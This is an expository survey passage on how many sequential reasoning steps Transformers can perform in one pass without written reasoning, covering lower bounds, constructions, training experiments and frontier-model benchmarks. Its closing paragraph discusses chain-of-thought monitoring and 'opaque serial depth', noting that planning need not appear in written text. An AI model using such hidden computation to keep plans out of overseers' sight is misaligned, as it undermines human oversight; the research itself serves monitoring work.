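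No proven bound rules out a four-layer network that solves eight hops on a sequence of 100 tokens. The lower bound for this task depends on a conjecture and has unspecified constants. The match with the formula suggests that training found networks like the known construction and did not find better ones.

Yang and colleagues tested their networks, which had no positional encodings, on strings longer than those in the training data. The ten-layer networks did poorly on a language that ten layers can recognise, so training was the obstacle in that case.

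Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, asked how many steps fit into one pass if a network uses only two matching operations. The prompt lists the links of a chain as pairs, such as 1 2, 2 3, 3 4, in any order, and ends with a starting symbol. The operations work as follows:

- In the first layer, the second symbol of each pair also stores the first.
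- In every later layer, each token collects everything stored by earlier tokens with which it shares a symbol.

If the pairs appear in chain order, the stretch of chain that a token stores doubles with each layer. If a pair comes after both of its neighbours, it can read both, and the stretch triples. After L layers, the last token stores between 2^(L−1) and 3^(L−1) symbols, or 4 to 9 for three layers. If the starting symbol is the first in the chain, storing 4 symbols allows three steps, the same number as in the construction of Sanford and colleagues. Otherwise, some of the stored symbols may precede the start, and these do not help to find the answer.

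The rules put no limit on how much one token can store. The three-layer networks that Tian and colleagues trained needed a large hidden dimension to reason in parallel like this.

### One to four functions in a single block

Eitan and colleagues trained small hybrid blocks, each with one full-attention layer followed by four layers that need less computation. Every layer had four heads and an embedding dimension of 16. The data were 250,000 sequences, each listing five random functions on 25 to 30 values as tables. At each table entry, the block had to apply the next one to four functions to the value stored there.

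Each block with multi-hop retrieval retrieved about 32 tokens in total, regardless of its number of hops. The table gives mean accuracy on unseen sequences over three training runs. Guessing gives about 4% accuracy.

| Block | 1 function | 2 functions | 3 functions | 4 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 83% | 44% | 6% | 4% |
| Two hops | 100% | 99% | 30% | 4% |
| Three hops | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
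| Four hops | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear attention | 100% | 58% | 15% | 9% |
| Sliding window of 32 tokens | 100% | 85% | 60% | 4% |

Accuracy drops where the theorem on retrieval hops would lead one to expect, but the theorem does not imply these failures. Its bound for a one-hop block is of order √N, about 5.5 for N = 30, while each layer here passes on 16 numbers of many bits each. The experiment measures how easily training finds a solution. With one hop, accuracy on a single function averaged 83%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. These figures fit two runs near 100% and one near 49%, so identical blocks trained on the same task reached very different accuracies.

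### When training provably finds the solution

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that training finds suitable weights for one task, depth-first search on a graph. A two-layer network carries out the search and writes each node it visits as a new token. Training adjusts only the attention scores of the second layer's two heads. The first layer, which copies each token's predecessor, is fixed, and so are the second layer's value and output matrices. One of the two trained heads moves the search forward to an unvisited child, and the other moves it back to the parent.

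All training examples use the same graph with its nodes renamed at random. The proof analyses training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and shows that the error goes to zero on every graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs that differ completely from the training graph.

In the experiment, the network trained for 10 million steps on graphs with 16 nodes. The test set was 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. The network learned most of them early. The last it learned were states in which the current node also has an edge back to its parent, and these took about 500 times as long as the rest.

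The result depends on the starting weights. If all the trainable weights start at the same value and the programmer uses the common convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0, the head that moves back never becomes active. Weights that solve the task still exist, but gradient flow does not reach them.

The paper also shows that deeper networks can search further ahead. For every k ≥ 3, it constructs a bidirectional network with k layers that checks, before each move, whether the target is within 2^(k−3) steps of one of the current node's children. With ten layers, that distance is 128 steps. The proof about training covers only the two-layer network.

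Language models trained on ordinary text learn composition late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could, without writing anything first, give a person's birth year when they had to find it through another person. Every model answered the one-step version correctly at least 99% of the time. On the two-step version, most models stayed close to random guessing. Only Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Two layers are enough in principle for two dependent look-ups, so a shortage of layers cannot explain these results.

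### Facts in the weights

Most questions used to test language models are about facts the model memorised, not tables in the prompt. The communication bounds do not apply to these questions, because a single position-wise function could map Chopin's name directly to his father's birthday.

Real networks have to store these facts where they can use them, and training does not always achieve that. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one of them was a real fact from their original training.

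*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. Models that had learned both facts combined them reliably when the second step resembled their training data, and failed when it did not. One possible reason is that the network has learned to look up the second fact in an early layer, but the first step finishes only in a later one, when that fact may be out of reach. As a remedy, the paper proposes a looped architecture, which runs the same layers repeatedly.

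### How many steps current models take without writing

In 2026, several researchers measured how well frontier models reason when they must answer immediately. In January, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested them on chains of well-known facts, with questions such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year equal to 1900 plus an element's atomic number. The question templates have many possible answers, so guessing the most common one succeeds less than 5% of the time.

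| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four steps. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are from runs with filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two steps and 18% on three. Opus 4's score on two steps rose from 31% to 52% with better-known facts.

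One test in the same study is closer to the setting of the theorems. Its prompt contained a complete table for each step, so the model needed no memorised knowledge. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered all of the two- and three-step questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Repetition also makes the task easier in theory, because tokens in a later copy can attend to the question in an earlier one.

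In a broader study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured task difficulty by the time people need. A model's time horizon is the typical human working time for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Across 14 models and 43 benchmarks, the horizon without written reasoning doubled about every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days), and GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes. A separate, earlier study of software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues say the difference arises because most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

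OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then exceeded the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, whereas extrapolation from earlier models had given about 7 minutes for 2028. The estimate is rough because Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, leaving few tasks hard enough to locate its limit. Astra made large gains on tasks that need sequential steps, including multi-hop look-ups.

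In September, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, with 540 attempts per model. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave his name to Belgrade's airport. Lengthening the chain lowered the scores:

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
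|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river described as the longest one through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra manages four to five hops when some facts are rare, and Sol two to three. He calls the test unsystematic and notes that a model may sometimes skip a step. The interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens for any attempt.

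Four or five hops is far fewer than the layers allow. A 30-layer network could follow about 30 steps even if it looked up only one table entry per layer, and the doubling constructions would allow many more. Recalling a rare fact from the weights probably takes several layers, and the layers that hold the facts must come in the right order.

Astra's architecture may explain part of its progress. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, Raschka discusses rumours that the model runs the same layers more than once. In the theorems, L counts layers as the network executes them, so a network that runs 30 layers twice has L = 60. The proof allows different weights in every layer, so it also covers networks that repeat layers. An ordinary 60-layer network can therefore compute anything the looped one can, but looping can change what the network learns in training. Subramani suggests that a looped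 model gets several chances to retrieve memorised facts from its early layers.

### Claims that models cannot reason

Papers often cite theorems of this kind to explain why language models fail. Chen and colleagues present theirs as a theoretical justification for Transformers' limits in sequential composition. They point to experiments from 2023 in which accuracy on multi-digit multiplication and logic puzzles fell quickly as the number of steps grew. A multiplication problem takes at most a few dozen tokens, and at that length the theorem rules out no network, so these failures must have another cause.

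Yang and colleagues summarise the theorem by writing that a network with too few layers would need an "impractically large width". The required width does grow as a power of n, but the exponent proven for two layers gives a required width of about 1 at a million tokens. A larger bound may be true, but nobody has proved one.

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVidBench*, use a different theorem to motivate a set of 100 questions about videos. They conclude from a result by Yao and colleagues that for every causal Transformer of fixed size, there is a task with enough steps that the model "fundamentally cannot solve" it in one pass. They state that this is a worst-case result that requires a sufficiently large number of steps and query-independent attention. The attention condition excludes retrieval heads, in which the query determines which token the head reads. The theorem also gives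 no reason to expect failure on video questions, which need only a few steps.

The benchmark's results suggest that the models are limited more by being unable to look at the video again than by a lack of depth. If depth were the main problem, letting the models write out their reasoning should help a great deal. For the four Qwen models in the test, written reasoning over the same video input added between 0 and 3 percentage points. Letting the models go back and inspect parts of the video added 21 to 27 points. An and colleagues note that more reasoning over a fixed set of images cannot replace looking again.

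Predictions based on observed failures have not lasted either. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out intermediate steps. His test was to add uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. By early 2026, both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

The theorems on L-sequential composition prove that writing out intermediate steps can replace depth once prompts are long enough, but they do not prove that models now in use need those steps for any particular question.

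The distinction matters for people who hope to detect dangerous plans by reading a model's written reasoning, because the theorems do not guarantee that long reasoning must appear in the text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much sequential computation an architecture allows between written steps. The measure is the length of the longest path through the computation that does not pass through something a person can read, such as a written token. Like L, it limits how many steps a model could take in sequence but does not show how many it has learned to take. According to Subramani, Astra's opaque serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten of the two-step questions right in the January test, while Astra often managed four or five steps on Subramani's questions.
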